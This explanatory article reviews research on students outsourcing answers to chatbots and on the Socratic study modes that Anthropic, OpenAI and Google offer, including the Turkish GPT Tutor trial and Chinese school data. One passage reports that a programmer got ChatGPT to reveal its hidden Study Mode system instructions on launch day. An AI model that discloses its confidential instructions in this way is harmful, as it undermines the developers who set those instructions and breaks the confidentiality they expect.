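# Answer outsourcing and AI tutors: do Socratic study modes protect learning?

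## What is answer outsourcing, and what are Socratic study modes?

Answer outsourcing is getting a chatbot to produce the answer to a task that a teacher set so the student would learn by doing it. A student might paste a worksheet of equations into ChatGPT and copy out the solutions, or have the chatbot write an essay. The habit seems to be common. Medzerian (2025), in *AI is changing how students learn — or avoid learning*, reported on a University of Southern California study in which most students used such tools to shortcut assignments unless their professors steered them toward more thoughtful use.

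The worry is that these students hand in better work but learn less from it. An experiment in a Turkish high school made that worry widely known. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*, the results suggested that students with an ordinary chatbot relied on it to solve problems and did not learn the underlying mathematics.

An ordinary or "open" chatbot is a general-purpose chatbot in its normal setting, where it answers students' questions directly. Since 2025 the large AI companies have also offered Socratic study modes, in which the chatbot replies with questions, hints and checks instead of giving the answer at once. Anthropic's Claude has Learning mode, OpenAI's ChatGPT has Study Mode, and Google's Gemini has Guided Learning.

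### Offloading, performance and learning

Answer outsourcing is one case of what psychologists call cognitive offloading, which means handing mental work to a tool. *Get the unbalance right* (Florean, Stragà and colleagues, 2026) quotes the standard definition from Risko and Gilbert, which covers any physical action that changes a task so that it demands less mental effort. Counting on one's fingers and writing a note both qualify.

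Much offloading is harmless. Reminders can cut memory errors by a factor of ten or more in experiments, according to *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, and people rarely set them to train their memory. *Outsourcing cognition* distinguishes assistive offloading, where the tool helps a person think, from substitutive offloading, where the tool replaces the thinking. Answer outsourcing is substitutive, and it replaces the thinking that the teacher set the task to prompt. Chatbots also make it very easy, because they can solve a photographed worksheet in seconds. People offload more when a tool responds quickly and takes few steps, according to research reviewed in *Supporting Cognition With Modern Technology*.

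Judging whether this harms the student requires distinguishing performance from learning. *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI* (Yan, Greiff and colleagues, 2025) defines performance as what someone observably does during a task, often with outside support, and learning as a lasting change that shows in what the person can later remember and apply alone. Its example is a student who crams the night before a test, scores well and cannot use the material later. With homework, performance is the quality of the work handed in. The gap between performance and learning is much older than chatbots. *Generativism* (2026) cites a 2015 review by Soderstrom and Bjork, who found that conditions that raise immediate performance often fail to produce lasting change.

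Laboratory experiments without any AI show the trade-off between immediate performance and later memory fairly clearly. Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff (2021), in *Consequences of cognitive offloading*, had 172 students copy layouts of 12 pictures from one window on a tablet to another, with only one window visible at a time. Students could offload the memorising by looking back at the original as often as they liked. For half of them, the original appeared only after a two-second delay. These students looked back less and did worse at the copying, but they remembered the layouts better in a surprise test at the end.

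In a second experiment, the researchers warned students about the memory test, and offloading still hurt their memory. In a third result, however, students forced to offload as much as possible made up for almost all of the loss when they knew a test was coming. So a student who uses a tool while trying to learn may do much better than one who only wants to finish. But copying pictures is very different from doing algebra, and these experiments cannot show how large any loss would be in a classroom.

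### How researchers measure learning

An unassisted test, which students take without AI, is needed to distinguish learning from performance. Scores from assisted practice, the work students do while AI is available, are not enough because they reflect the chatbot's help as well as the student's knowledge.

Much of the early research did not distinguish between the two. For example, Deng and colleagues conducted a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many others) of whether ChatGPT improves learning, and reported a large gain in "academic performance". Yan and colleagues criticise this meta-analysis, and *The Wrong Test* (2026), a post on a researcher's blog, breaks down the 51 studies behind the estimate. Nine let students use ChatGPT during the assessment, 33 did not report whether they did, and only nine clearly prohibited it. Some of the gain may therefore reflect the quality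 of ChatGPT's answers.

The other difficulty is that students who choose to use a chatbot differ from students who do not. They may be weaker at the subject, busier, or keener. A randomised trial assigns people or whole classes to conditions by chance, so researchers can attribute a difference in outcomes to the condition. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) ran a randomised trial in which undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay with or without AI. The students then took one unaided test immediately and another a week later to check whether they had retained what they learned.

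In a trial outside the laboratory, some students never open the tool that researchers offer them. Dropping those students from the analysis would bring back the self-selection that random assignment removed, because the remaining students chose to use the tool. Researchers therefore often report an intention-to-treat effect, which is the average effect of being offered the tool, counting students who ignored it. Suppose researchers offer a study mode to 100 students, 40 use it and gain 5 points each, and the other 60 gain nothing. The intention-to-treat effect is 2 points. That is the relevant number for a school deciding whether to provide the tool, though a student who fully intends to use it might care more about the 5-point gain. Liu, Sweet and colleagues (2026) also framed their question around access in *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*,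 a trial with 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors.

A two-point gain may mean far more on one test than on another, so studies usually report effects in standard deviations (SD), which measure how widely scores spread around their average. If a test's SD is 10 points, a gain of 0.2 SD is 2 points. If scores follow a bell curve, that gain would move a student from the middle of the class to ahead of about 58% of it.

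### Why skipping the effort can cost learning

Learning science gives several reasons to expect students to learn less when they skip the work. The best-tested is retrieval practice, the finding that recalling something strengthens memory more than rereading it does. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians’ medical expertise* describes the basic experiment. Everyone studies the same material, then one group restudies it while the other spends the same amount of time taking a test on it, so any later difference comes from the testing rather than extra exposure. *Does pre-testing promote better retention than post-testing?* cites a meta-analysis of 61 such studies that found an average advantage of 0.50 SD, and another that found an advantage of 0.61 SD when comparing retrieval with a wider range of study methods. The benefit also carries over to new uses of the material (0.40 SD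 on average), though not for every kind of content.

*Retrieval practice transfer effects for multielement event triplets* explains that the advantage of retrieval practice over rereading shows best when the final test comes a day to a week later. After a shorter delay, students who reread can do just as well. A student who copies a chatbot's answer doesn't practice retrieving anything from memory, but a quiz at the end of the same lesson could easily fail to show the harm to learning.

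Self-explanation means putting into one's own words why a step works. It fits a more general finding that Pisan (2026), in *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer*, draws from decades of research: learning depends on students constructing and applying a solution, and they learn more this way than by passively receiving one. A student can read a chatbot's finished solution and agree with every line without constructing anything.

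Scaffolding is graduated help that gives a stuck student just enough to keep going. Pisan summarizes the tutoring research as showing that feedback on each step works nearly as well as a human tutor, while feedback that only reveals the answer is among the least effective kinds. The need for scaffolding is also a reason not to simply refuse help, because a student who cannot begin has nothing to retrieve or explain. For that student, a tutor who only asks questions may be no better than no help at all.

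### One equation, two replies

In an invented example, a student types 3x + 5 = 20 and asks for x. An open chatbot replies that subtracting 5 from both sides leaves 3x = 15 and that dividing by 3 gives x = 5, and the exchange ends.

When a student asks for help with 3x + 5 = 20, a chatbot in a study mode asks what they would subtract from both sides first. The student says 5 and works out that 3x = 15. The chatbot then asks how to get from 3x to x. If the student is stuck, it hints that 3x means 3 times x and asks what undoes multiplying. Once the student reaches x = 5, the chatbot asks why each step had to be done to both sides, then gives them 4x + 7 = 31 to try without hints.

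Either way, the student writes x = 5 in the homework, and a teacher marking it cannot tell which conversation took place, though an unassisted test the following week might show the difference.

Hints and giveaways are harder to tell apart than the example suggests. *EduFair-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for AI tutors, counts an answer as leaked if the tutor states any part of it, or a key intermediate result that the student was supposed to derive. For 2 × 12, even "20 + 4" counts as a leak. By that standard, a tutor leaks the answer by stating "3x = 15" but not by asking what to subtract.

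### How the companies built the modes

Chatbots do not behave like the second tutor by default. Google's researchers wrote in *LearnLM* (2024) that developers tuned the systems of the time to present information rather than to engage people in learning as a human tutor would. The companies have changed this mostly with system instructions, text that a developer places before the conversation and that takes precedence over what the user types later. The model generates each reply from both the instructions and the conversation.

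Anthropic's Learning mode came first. *Introducing Claude for Education* (Anthropic, 2025) announced it on 2 April 2025 as part of a version of Claude for universities, starting with Northeastern University, the London School of Economics and Champlain College. The mode worked inside Projects, where students save conversations about a particular assignment or topic. Anthropic designed it to guide students rather than give answers ("How would you approach this problem?"), question their reasoning ("What evidence supports your conclusion?"), bring out the principle behind a specific problem, and supply templates for work such as research papers and study guides. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, told Fore (2025), in *President of $61.5 billion Anthropic makes a case for AI*, "Claude will not just write an essay for you."

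Anthropic opened the mode to all Claude users on 14 August 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *Claude’s new ‘learning modes’ take on ChatGPT’s Study Mode*. It became an option called "Learning" in a menu of reply styles, and users could switch it off at any time. In Engadget's *Anthropic brings Claude's learning mode to regular users and devs*, Anthropic's education lead, Drew Bent, said the idea came from university students who had noticed that copying and pasting from a chatbot was bad for their long-term learning. VentureBeat reported that the new modes ran on modified system instructions rather than specially trained models. Learning has since become a "skill", an add-on that users have to find in a directory and install, according to Anthropic's *Styles are moving to skills*.

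OpenAI launched Study Mode on 29 July 2025. According to OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025), it runs on custom system instructions written with teachers, scientists and education experts, and its features include Socratic questions, hints, prompts for self-reflection and knowledge checks. OpenAI said it chose this approach because it could revise the instructions quickly, "even if it results in some inconsistent behavior and mistakes across conversations", and that it planned to train the behaviour into its main models later.

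OpenAI did not print the instructions in its announcement, but the programmer Simon Willison got ChatGPT to output them on launch day. Willison (2025) tried several approaches and got the same text each time, which is decent evidence that it is genuine, though OpenAI's announcement does not confirm it. Willison posted the whole text online under the username simonw (2025). The instructions tell the model to find out the student's level, build on what the student already knows and never ask more than one question at a time. They include self-explanation (have the user "explain it back") and retrieval practice, in quizzes that allow two attempts before the model reveals the answer. For a maths or logic problem, they tell the model "DO NOT SOLVE IT", but only "in your first response". A more general ban on doing the user's homework covers later responses.

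Google's Guided Learning followed on 6 August 2025. *Guided Learning in Gemini* (Heymans, 2025) describes probing, open-ended questions and step-by-step help. It also reports that Google had found better prompting alone "wasn't enough", so the company combined instructions with training. *How Gemini's Guided Learning can help you study more effectively* (Meares, 2025) reports that the instructions tell the model to ask about ambiguous requests and to guide users to a homework answer rather than give it directly. The training comes from LearnLM, a family of models that Google tuned for teaching. Google's researchers started each training conversation with a different instruction describing the teaching behaviour in it. They also had people rate replies on how well they followed such instructions, and trained the model further on those ratings. In November 2026, *Designing responsible AI for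 learning* (Phillips, 2026) announced that Google was bringing Guided Learning to its search engine and to Google Classroom.

Neither method guarantees that the model will withhold the answer. An instruction changes how likely each reply is, but does not by itself check replies before the student sees them. *LearnLM* reports that teaching instructions are harder for models to follow than most, because they are complex and nuanced and no simple check can verify them. Pisan, who built a tutor for university programming courses, calls prompt instructions "necessary but not sufficient", because one prompt has to make the model warm, Socratic, accurate and unwilling to reveal the answer, and these aims conflict when a student presses the model. OpenAI's help page for the current version, *Using study mode in ChatGPT*, still warns that Study Mode may sometimes give a direct answer, and advises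 students to ask for hints instead when it does.

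## What did the Turkish high school experiment show?

The Turkish experiment took place in autumn 2023, well before the companies launched their study modes, but it tested a similar idea. Some students practised maths with a chatbot that answered when asked, some with a chatbot told to give hints instead, and some with no AI. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, a July 2024 working paper by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, reported that students with the ordinary chatbot did better than the no-AI group while they had it, but worse once they no longer had it. The headline figures are the same in the 2025 version in the journal PNAS, *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, and in the April 2026 revision of the working paper.

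### How the trial worked

Nearly 1,000 students took part, in about fifty classes across grades 9 to 11 of one large school. Each class had four 90-minute sessions, which covered about 15% of the semester's maths. In each session, the teacher first reviewed a topic and solved examples on the board. Students then worked through practice problems and sat an exam with no books, notes or laptops.

The teachers wrote each exam problem to match a practice problem closely. In one grade 11 session, students practised finding the line through (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. On the exam, they had to find the line through (1, −2) perpendicular to −x + 2y = 4. Students who had worked out the practice problem would need only one more fact, the rule for perpendicular slopes, but those who had copied the answer would have learned very little they could use. Practice and exam both counted toward final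 grades, so students had a reason to take the exam seriously, but also to get the practice answers any way they could.

Only the practice period differed between groups. The control classes used their textbooks and notes. The other classes also got laptops running GPT Base or GPT Tutor, two chat programs built on OpenAI's GPT-4, and staff watched to make sure nobody opened another website. The researchers assigned whole classes to groups, but the school already placed students in ordinary classes at random, so the students also ended up in their groups by chance. Honours classes were not filled at random, so the researchers excluded them from the main analysis, which covered 839 students. Independent graders marked the papers so that teachers' expectations of their own students could not affect the scores.

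### Two prompts for the same problem

GPT Base and GPT Tutor looked the same on screen. The difference was in their system instructions, or prompts.

GPT Base's prompt for the parallel-line problem was a few sentences long. It contained the problem, asked the model to tutor the student through it, and added, "Please follow the student's instructions carefully." GPT Base differed slightly from ordinary ChatGPT because it had a tutoring role, but it would still usually give an answer to a student who asked for one.

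GPT Tutor's prompt was much longer. It instructed the model to ask what the student had done so far and where they were stuck, and to wait for a reply before helping. The model should then give as little information as possible, adding more only if the student kept struggling. A hint could include the next step, but never the full solution. If the student offered an answer, the model should say whether it was right, and ask for an explanation if the student had reached it without help.

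The prompt also included the teachers' solution, along with advice specific to this problem. In the solution, the original line has slope 2/3 and parallel lines have equal slopes, so the new line is y − 3 = (2/3)(x + 2), which simplifies to 2x − 3y + 13 = 0. According to the advice, the model should start by asking what the student knew about the slopes of parallel lines. If the student said the slope was 2, the model should warn them that the equation was not yet in the form that shows the slope. If the student saw that the answer must look like 2x − 3y + c = 0, the model should agree but leave them to find c.

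The tutor could have been better designed. Its prompt described the lesson as conditional propositions, a topic in logic, although the problem was geometry. It also let students submit guesses until the model confirmed one. Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, told Dolan, "We tested one tool with fairly simple prompt engineering" (*Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, 2026).

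### The scores

The researchers compared the groups using a statistical method called regression, which let them adjust for students' earlier grades and for differences between teachers, graders, grade levels and sessions. The table converts their results to a 100-point scale.

| | Average without AI | Effect of GPT Base | Effect of GPT Tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | 28.4 | +13.7 (7.6 to 19.8) | +36.1 (29.8 to 42.4) |
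| Exam | 32.1 | −5.4 (−9.7 to −1.1) | −0.4 (−2.9 to +2.1) |

The brackets show approximate 95% ranges, which extend 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate. A standard error measures how much an estimate would vary by chance if someone repeated the study. For the exam, the standard error was 2.2 points for GPT Base and 1.3 for GPT Tutor.

The well-known percentages come from dividing each effect by the average score without AI. GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and GPT Tutor raised them by 127%, while GPT Base lowered exam scores by 17%. That 17% is a loss of about five marks out of 100 (about 0.19 SD) on an exam where the average was 32.

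"I wasn't expecting AI to harm student learning", Sungu told Dolan. The evidence that it did is fairly good, but the size of the loss is much less certain. The 95% range runs from a 3% drop to a 30% drop. Before the trial, the researchers had also registered a simpler comparison of the groups' unadjusted averages, which put the loss at 3.5 points, or 11%. Adding the honours classes or more information about the students to the regression gave losses between about 4 and 7 points. Three main-sample class sessions in the GPT Base group went ahead without the chatbot, mostly because of technical problems or late laptops. Excluding the sessions that missed their assigned tool made almost no difference to the results.

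The researchers detected no effect of GPT Tutor on exam scores, but they could not rule one out. Their estimate is consistent with anything from a loss of about 9% to a gain of about 7%, relative to the average without AI. The evidence that GPT Tutor was less harmful than GPT Base is stronger. In the simpler analysis, GPT Tutor students scored 2.8 points higher on the exam than GPT Base students. A gap that large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time if the tools were equally good.

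GPT Tutor's results also show that practice scores can overstate how much students learn from a tutor. Its students averaged about 65 in practice, more than double the textbook group's score, but only about 32 on the exam minutes later, about the same as the textbook group. Both chatbots also narrowed the gap between stronger and weaker students during practice, but Bastani and colleagues found that the gap didn't narrow on the exam.

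### Did students use the chatbot as a crutch?

Bastani and colleagues considered two explanations for the harm. GPT Base's mistakes might have misled students, or students might have used it as a "crutch", copying its answers instead of doing the thinking.

GPT Base was right only 51% of the time when the researchers asked it "What is the answer?" ten times for each of the 57 practice problems. It used a wrong method in 42% of its replies, and in another 8% it used a sound method but made an arithmetic error.

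The researchers estimated that during practice, students using GPT Base scored about 36 points more than the textbook group on problems it always got right, but had no advantage on problems where it always used a wrong method. Its arithmetic slips lowered practice scores about as much as its wrong methods did. This suggests that students were copying the solutions rather than reading them carefully, because a high school student should find an arithmetic slip easier to catch than a flawed method.

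If students had also learned wrong methods from GPT Base, they should have done especially badly on exam problems that matched the practice problems where it used wrong methods most often. The researchers found no clear sign of this. Exam scores differed by an estimated 2.9 points between problems where GPT Base always used a wrong method and problems where it never did, which is well within what chance could produce.

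This supports the crutch explanation, but it doesn't rule out some harm from mistakes. The 2.9-point estimate ranges from a loss of 10.7 points to a gain of 4.9. Arithmetic errors had a larger estimated effect on the exam, 9.9 points, which fell just short of statistical significance. Multiplying both effects by how often GPT Base made each kind of error suggests that mistakes account for roughly 2 of the 5.4 points lost. The researchers estimated that a GPT Base that never erred would have lowered scores by 3.5 points, with a range from a loss of 8.8 to a gain of 1.8. Most of the harm therefore probably came from something other than mistakes, though these estimates are too imprecise to be sure.

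The chat logs provide some evidence that students copied answers. In the first session, 38% of the opening messages to GPT Base only repeated the question, 29% asked for the answer, and 8% asked for help. This habit persisted as students got used to the tool. By the fourth session, 26% of opening messages repeated the question and 36% asked for the answer.

Students using GPT Tutor started out similarly, with 31% of their opening messages repeating the question. By the fourth session, only 13% of opening messages repeated it, while 24% contained an attempted answer and 22% were requests for help. These students also sent more messages per problem than GPT Base students and spent about two minutes longer on the chatbot per session than the GPT Base average of 15.5 minutes.

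Some of that extra activity follows from the design, since a chatbot that asks for the student's working needs more messages to make progress. The requests for help were also mostly one stock phrase, so they are weak evidence of how hard students were thinking. The attempted answers are better evidence, because the student had to produce something first, though some may have been guesses. The researchers randomised which chatbot students used, but not whether they copied, so the trial can't show how much learning a student lost by copying rather than using GPT Base more carefully.

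### What students thought they had learned

After each exam, students rated how much they had learned and how well they had done. GPT Base's students gave ratings similar to the textbook group's, although they had scored lower. GPT Tutor's students rated their exam performance higher than the textbook group did, although the two groups scored about the same. They also rated the practice session as more useful.

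Students were asked how much time they would give up on a 30-minute exam to have the AI's help. Compared with the textbook group, students who had used GPT Base offered about 2 minutes more, and those who had used GPT Tutor offered about 4 minutes more. High achievers were over-optimistic too, according to Knowledge at Wharton.

Students who cannot tell that copying has harmed their learning have little reason to stop, and they cannot tell from their practice marks, which went up. This is also a reason to be cautious about surveys in which students report that an AI tutor helped them learn. Students would have rated GPT Tutor well in such a survey, but they did not do detectably better on the exam than students with textbooks.

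### What the trial leaves open

Unlike GPT Base, GPT Tutor withheld full solutions from students and was given the teachers' correct solutions and notes on common mistakes. The trial tested these two differences together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Separating their effects would take at least two more groups, one with a chatbot that had the solutions but gave answers freely, and one with a chatbot that gave hints without having the solutions.

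The error analysis suggests that withholding answers did more to protect learning than preventing mistakes did, since mistakes seemed to explain less than half of the harm. But that analysis is imprecise, and the teachers' notes may have improved the hints in ways other than keeping them accurate. The companies' study modes do not normally come with a teacher's solution to each homework problem, so GPT Tutor's result is only indirect evidence about them.

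The setting also made GPT Tutor harder to avoid than a study mode would be at home. Students assigned to it couldn't switch to GPT Base or open ChatGPT in another tab, and two adults were in the room to stop them from trying. The students could ignore the chatbot and use their books, but they had no easy way to outsource the answers. The trial shows what happened when students had a chatbot that gave hints and no easier option, while most students doing homework do have an easier option.

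The textbook group had no laptops, so part of any difference could come from the laptops rather than the chatbot. Laptop distraction is unlikely to explain the harm, though, because the GPT Tutor students also had laptops and showed no clear loss.

The exam came straight after practice, and there was no later test. Given the research on retrieval practice, the trial could have missed part of the harm from copying. It could also have missed a delayed benefit from GPT Tutor. Sungu later took part in a trial by Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues that included a delayed test.

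Finally, the trial covered only one school and one subject. About 77% of the students in the main analysis had two parents with university degrees, and 62% had private tutors, so many had help that students elsewhere lack. Sungu's team also ran the trial when chatbots were new to most classrooms. The effects might differ in writing, where there is often no single correct answer to copy. Dolan also reports this limit.

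### Would a more accurate chatbot do more harm or less?

A chatbot that gets half of its maths problems wrong is no longer typical. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a trial in UK classrooms, reviewers found five factual errors in 3,617 messages drafted by Google's LearnLM. The gap is very large, even though errors in tutoring messages are not directly comparable to wrong final answers.

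More accurate answers could reduce the harm, because a correct solution will not mislead students, and those who read it closely may learn from it. The Turkish data weakly support this, since the estimated exam loss falls from 5.4 points to 3.5 when GPT Base's errors are removed.

But that estimate assumes students would behave the same way with a reliable chatbot. Some of GPT Base's students may have noticed that it was often wrong and gone back to their own work. With a chatbot that is nearly always right, they would have less reason to check its answers or attempt the problem themselves. There is some evidence of growing reliance outside the trial. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) compared the time students spent on word problems, which ChatGPT could readily solve, with their time on graph problems, which it could not. Among high school students, time on word problems fell relative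 to graph problems by about 3.4% each quarter after ChatGPT's release, and by about 31% overall. Models improved over that period, but more students also started using them, so the decline can't be attributed to accuracy alone.

The Turkish trial cannot settle which effect would be larger, but it gives a clearer idea of what would happen to homework. On the problems GPT Base always got right, its students' practice advantage was about 36 points, compared with 14 across all problems, and as large as GPT Tutor's. An accurate open chatbot would probably make copied homework look much better, so even if students lost slightly less on the exam, their teachers would find it harder to anticipate the loss.

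## Do later studies find the same harm?

Some later studies find harm, but others find no effect or a benefit. The largest study to report harm, *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026), analysed 30 months of school records on 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12 in China. These students chose their own tools and how to use them, unlike the Turkish students, who used a chatbot in four supervised lessons.

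### Homework and exams in one Chinese county

The students all lived in one county in central China. In a June 2025 survey, about 80% said they used generative AI, up from almost none in 2022. Doubao and DeepSeek were among the most popular tools. The schools' online platform recorded homework scores and the time between opening an assignment and submitting it.

About six months after students started using AI, their homework scores were 18% higher and their average time per assignment had fallen from 64 minutes to 45. Their scores on monthly closed-book exams were 20% lower.

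These percentages are relative to the average score among students who had not started using AI. If that average were 70 marks out of 100, a 20% fall would be 14 marks. The fall is 1.4 SD, which is extremely large for an education study, partly because the researchers averaged each student's results over seven to nine subjects. Averaging evens out good and bad results, which narrows the spread between students. For maths alone, the loss was 22%, or 0.84 SD.

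Measured in standard deviations, the Chinese maths loss is more than four times as large as the Turkish loss (0.84 against 0.19), although Strömberg and colleagues describe their result as comparable to the 17% loss in Turkey. The percentages look closer because Turkish exam scores were so low that losing a few marks was a large percentage drop.

### Separating AI from the students who use it

Because students chose whether to use AI, the researchers used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares changes in scores rather than the scores themselves:

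effect = (users' score after starting − users' score before) − (non-users' later score − non-users' earlier score)

If users fall from 100 to 80 after they start, while students who never start stay at 100 over the same months, the estimated effect is −20. Any fixed difference between the groups, such as family income, cancels out. Students started in different months, so the researchers made a separate comparison for each starting month and averaged the results.

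The method works only if both groups' exam scores would have followed the same trend without AI. That looks plausible here. In the ten months before students started using AI, their average scores stayed within about 0.2% of those of students who never used it, and the two groups had similar backgrounds.

A harder problem is that something else may change just as a student starts using AI. A student who loses interest in school might turn to AI to finish homework quickly, and would have done worse on exams anyway. Strömberg and colleagues reply that exam averages almost never fall this far for other reasons. Only five students who were not using AI had a drop of more than 20% over six months. If loss of interest were the main cause, many more students should have had such drops in 2022 and 2023, when few of them used AI. Their reply is fairly convincing, though smaller changes could still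 explain part of the loss.

Students reported from memory when they started using each app, although teachers asked them to check when they had registered. If students had reported starting later than they actually did, their scores would have begun to fall before the reported date, but the scores showed no such early decline. The teachers' own exams don't explain the result either, because the loss was about 23% on exams that the whole county took.

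The evidence on entrance exams is weaker because students take each exam only once. Strömberg and colleagues estimate losses of 24% on the high school entrance exam and 18% on the college entrance exam among students who had used AI for at least two years. Across all users, the estimated loss was about 7% on each exam.

### Which students lost most

The losses were concentrated among students who finished their homework unusually fast. After more than five months of AI use, 81% of users took less than 50 minutes per assignment, which was faster than even the quickest non-users. These fast users had high homework scores and very low exam scores, as one would expect from answer outsourcing. Users who took 50 to 65 minutes did about as well on exams as non-users who took the same time. Before they started using AI, these slower users had exam scores close to average.

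This does not prove that slowing down would have protected the fast finishers, because students chose how long to spend. Those who took longer may have had stricter parents or known better how to learn with AI. Exam losses also rose with reported AI use, from about 5% for students who reported up to an hour a week to about 30% for those who reported five hours or more.

It is hard to see why the loss was so large, since students saved only about 2.2 to 2.8 hours of homework a week, or 5–6% of their total study time. Strömberg and colleagues suggest that homework teaches more per hour than other study, that students also outsourced other schoolwork, and that students who skipped the practice may have learned less in later lessons. These explanations are plausible, but they did not test them directly. The evidence that AI use lowered scores is therefore stronger than the evidence on how much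 it lowered them.

The study also found no sign that more accurate chatbots do more harm. The loss after five months of use shrank from about 25% in early 2023 to about 16% in June 2025, as chatbots improved a great deal. This doesn't show that accuracy helped, because students or teachers may have adapted.

### A course tutor that lowered grades

The trial of course-integrated AI tutoring by Liu, Sweet and colleagues also found harm, but the harm looks different. At the University of Maryland in autumn 2025, the researchers grouped instructors who taught the same or similar courses, then randomly assigned some to have an AI tutor on their course website. The tutor ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and drew its answers from materials the instructor selected. Instructors could choose direct instruction or a tutoring mode, so the trial doesn't show the effect of withholding answers.

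Among sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 SD lower where students had the tutor. Across all courses, they were 0.29 SD lower (P < 0.10). If the tutor had no effect, a gap this large would arise by chance less than 10% of the time, but researchers usually look for less than 5%. The researchers also randomised 30 instructors rather than the 2,379 students individually, so a few strict graders in one group could shift the result.

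Students with the tutor were also active on the course website on fewer days, and their recorded participation there, which includes discussion posts, quizzes and assignment submissions, was 0.90 SD lower. But their homework scores were no better than other students', and may have been worse. Answer outsourcing should raise homework scores, as it seems to have done in China. The Maryland students may instead have become less involved in the course because they had the tutor to consult.

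A final grade also differs from an unassisted test because it usually includes coursework, so missing assignments could lower it even if students learned just as much.

About 73.8% of the students' requests were for information, explanations or solutions, 11.3% were for practice or test preparation, and only 0.7% were for feedback on the student's own work. The largest category includes requests from students who wanted to understand something and from students who wanted an answer to copy, so it doesn't show how common either was. Liu, Sweet and colleagues caution that these categories are not direct evidence of cognitive offloading. The estimated loss in grades was more than twice as large for students who were the first in their family to attend college.

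### A trial in which an open chatbot helped

The trial by Contractor and Reyes found a benefit, even though the AI group had ordinary ChatGPT with no special instructions. The 210 students, all at Middlebury College, had up to 35 minutes to study blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay of about 500 words. Those allowed to use AI scored 0.25 SD higher on the immediate test, with about 63% of answers correct compared with 56% for the other students. They were still 0.27 SD ahead a week later. These are intention-to-treat effects, so they include the roughly 31% of students allowed to use AI who did not use it.

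The difference in tasks probably explains much of the contrast with Turkey. Students there could copy a solution and skip practice they needed for the exam. The Middlebury test covered facts and concepts in an unfamiliar topic, so a student who asked ChatGPT to explain carbon capture was studying for it, and explanations were the most common use. AI could most easily take over the drafting, but the test did not measure that.

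The students also differed, with an average grade of 3.68 out of 4 and admissions test scores around the 93rd percentile. They knew a test was coming, and each correct answer improved their odds of winning a $100 prize. In the picture-copying experiments, expecting a test reduced the harm from heavy offloading.

Time may matter most to whether AI harms learning. Students with AI spent as long on the task as students without it, but they spent 10% less of that time drafting and more of it reading and searching. In China, students used AI to finish sooner.

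AI access increased cheating on the test, which may have inflated the immediate gain. The gain also faded among students with low grades, from 0.40 SD at first to 0.03 SD after a week, but grew among students with high grades.

Another trial found a similar benefit. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025), 334 university students studied for an exam from a textbook, some with an AI tutor. Access to the tutor raised scores by 0.23 standard deviations. Students who had to read alone for ten minutes before they could use the tutor did worse than those who had it throughout, according to a Stanford University review by Walker, Fesler and colleagues (2026).

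### Giving up after the AI is gone

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested whether people try less hard after using AI. They paid adults a flat fee to solve fraction problems online, with no penalty for wrong answers or skipping. Some participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar, preloaded with the correct solution to each problem. After about a dozen problems, the researchers removed the AI without warning, and everyone attempted three more problems alone.

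In the first experiment, people who had used AI solved 57% of the final problems and skipped 20%, while the control group solved 74% and skipped 11%. But the researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the early problems, and people with AI could solve three without knowing any fractions. So they ran a second experiment, with 585 people in the analysis, and based exclusions on a pretest instead. The gap in problems solved shrank to 71% against 77%, or 0.20 SD. The AI group skipped 10% of problems and the control group 7%, a difference that could easily be chance.

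The drop in scores is therefore better established than the drop in persistence. The lower scores also show that a chatbot can do harm without making mistakes, which the Turkish trial could not establish with GPT Base. It is less clear how far the result applies to learning something new, since the participants were adults practising a skill they had studied at school.

Most of the AI group (61%) said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, about the same as the control group. The groups had similar pretest scores. But people chose how to use the AI, and those who asked for answers may have cared less about the task.

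### International test scores and the Stanford review

In September 2026, the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published results from PISA 2025, its international test of 15-year-olds. Students who used AI daily or almost daily to draft writing assignments averaged 481 in science, compared with 509 for those who never or almost never did, according to The Star's *School students who use AI get worse test scores, OECD warns* (2026).

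This is a correlation, and students may turn to AI because they are already struggling. The OECD chapter that reports the results, *Student school life and beyond*, cautions that they may reflect which students adopt AI and how those students use it. Family background seems unlikely to explain the gap, since students who did not use AI tended to come from poorer homes, and poorer students usually score lower.

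Scores also varied with students' reasons for using AI. Students who used it weekly "to help me learn" scored about the same as non-users after the OECD adjusted for family background. Daily and occasional users both scored lower, so scores did not fall steadily as AI use increased.

Walker and colleagues included only studies that could test cause and effect, which left 52 of the 1,686 papers in Stanford's repository in June 2026. Many of the others never attempted such a test. Higher standards seem necessary because, according to the education research centre NEPC, a journal has retracted a widely read meta-analysis by Wang and Fan over discrepancies in the analysis. It had reported large gains from ChatGPT.

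Walker and colleagues conclude that AI appears better for learning when students use it to understand material than to produce work, but that neither use consistently improves learning. Their review includes a trial in which Brazilian undergraduates prepared a presentation with or without ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT spent 3.2 hours preparing, compared with 5.8 hours for those without it, and scored lower on a surprise test 45 days later. The review also includes a semester-long trial in which an AI tutor for a university maths course improved homework but had no significant effect on unassisted exams.

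*Does AI Change How Students Learn*, a smaller classroom comparison, also found no effect. A university teacher, rojasc, allowed AI in one section of a course and banned it in another. Students with AI felt more efficient and confident but did no better on supervised exams.

### Which explanation fits best?

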